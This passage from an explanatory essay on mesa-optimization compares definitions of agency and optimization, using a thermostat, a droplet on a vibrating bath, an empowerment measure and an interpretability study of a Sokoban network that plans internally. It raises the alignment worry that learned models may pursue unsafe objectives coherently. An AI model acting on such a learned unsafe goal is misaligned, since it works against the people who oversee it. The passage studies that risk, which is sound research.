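In a later review of his 2018 argument, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but he knew of nobody who had developed the kind of definition he had hoped for. Hubinger and colleagues also qualify their own definition in a footnote, saying that their real concern is systems that push coherently towards an unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

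*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still introduces a mesa-optimizer as a model that performs an optimization itself, for instance by planning, when memorizing a good output for every situation would be harder. This description is enough to explain the worry about learned goals, but not to distinguish planning from other processes.

Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, gives a stricter account of when a physical system computes on its own. The paper considers a droplet bouncing across a vibrating liquid. The droplet leaves waves that record its path, and the slope of those waves steers it. Dehghani counts this as memory with feedback but not as autonomous computation, because an experimenter has to trigger the step that erases the waves. In an autonomous computer, some internal state must select the next operation. The thermostat appears to meet this condition, since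 the position of its switch determines whether the room warms or cools, while the ball in the bowl follows one law throughout. But the criterion is about computing, so it doesn't settle whether the thermostat optimizes, and a program can meet it without searching.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, proposes detecting mesa-optimizers by how close they come to an ideal agent that balances curiosity with empowerment. Empowerment is the amount of information a system can pass to the world through its actions. The cap and the ball choose no actions, so they would have no empowerment, and a thermostat could pass on at most one bit per choice between "on" and "off". Kapelko's measure thus replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system searches with a matter of degree, and it measures agency more than optimization.

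The most concrete progress has come from examining the internals of a trained network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Some groups of the network's internal numbers record the player's planned path, and other parts of the network extend that path. The paper presents the network as a real example of an agentic mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned way of valuing plans.

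It isn't clear, though, that the network strictly meets the 2019 definition. Its preference for shorter paths is implicit in the dynamics of its planning, much as the ball's tendency to move lower is implicit in the slope of the bowl. Unlike the ball, the network has a plan, which is a path that it hasn't yet taken and that can turn out to be wrong.
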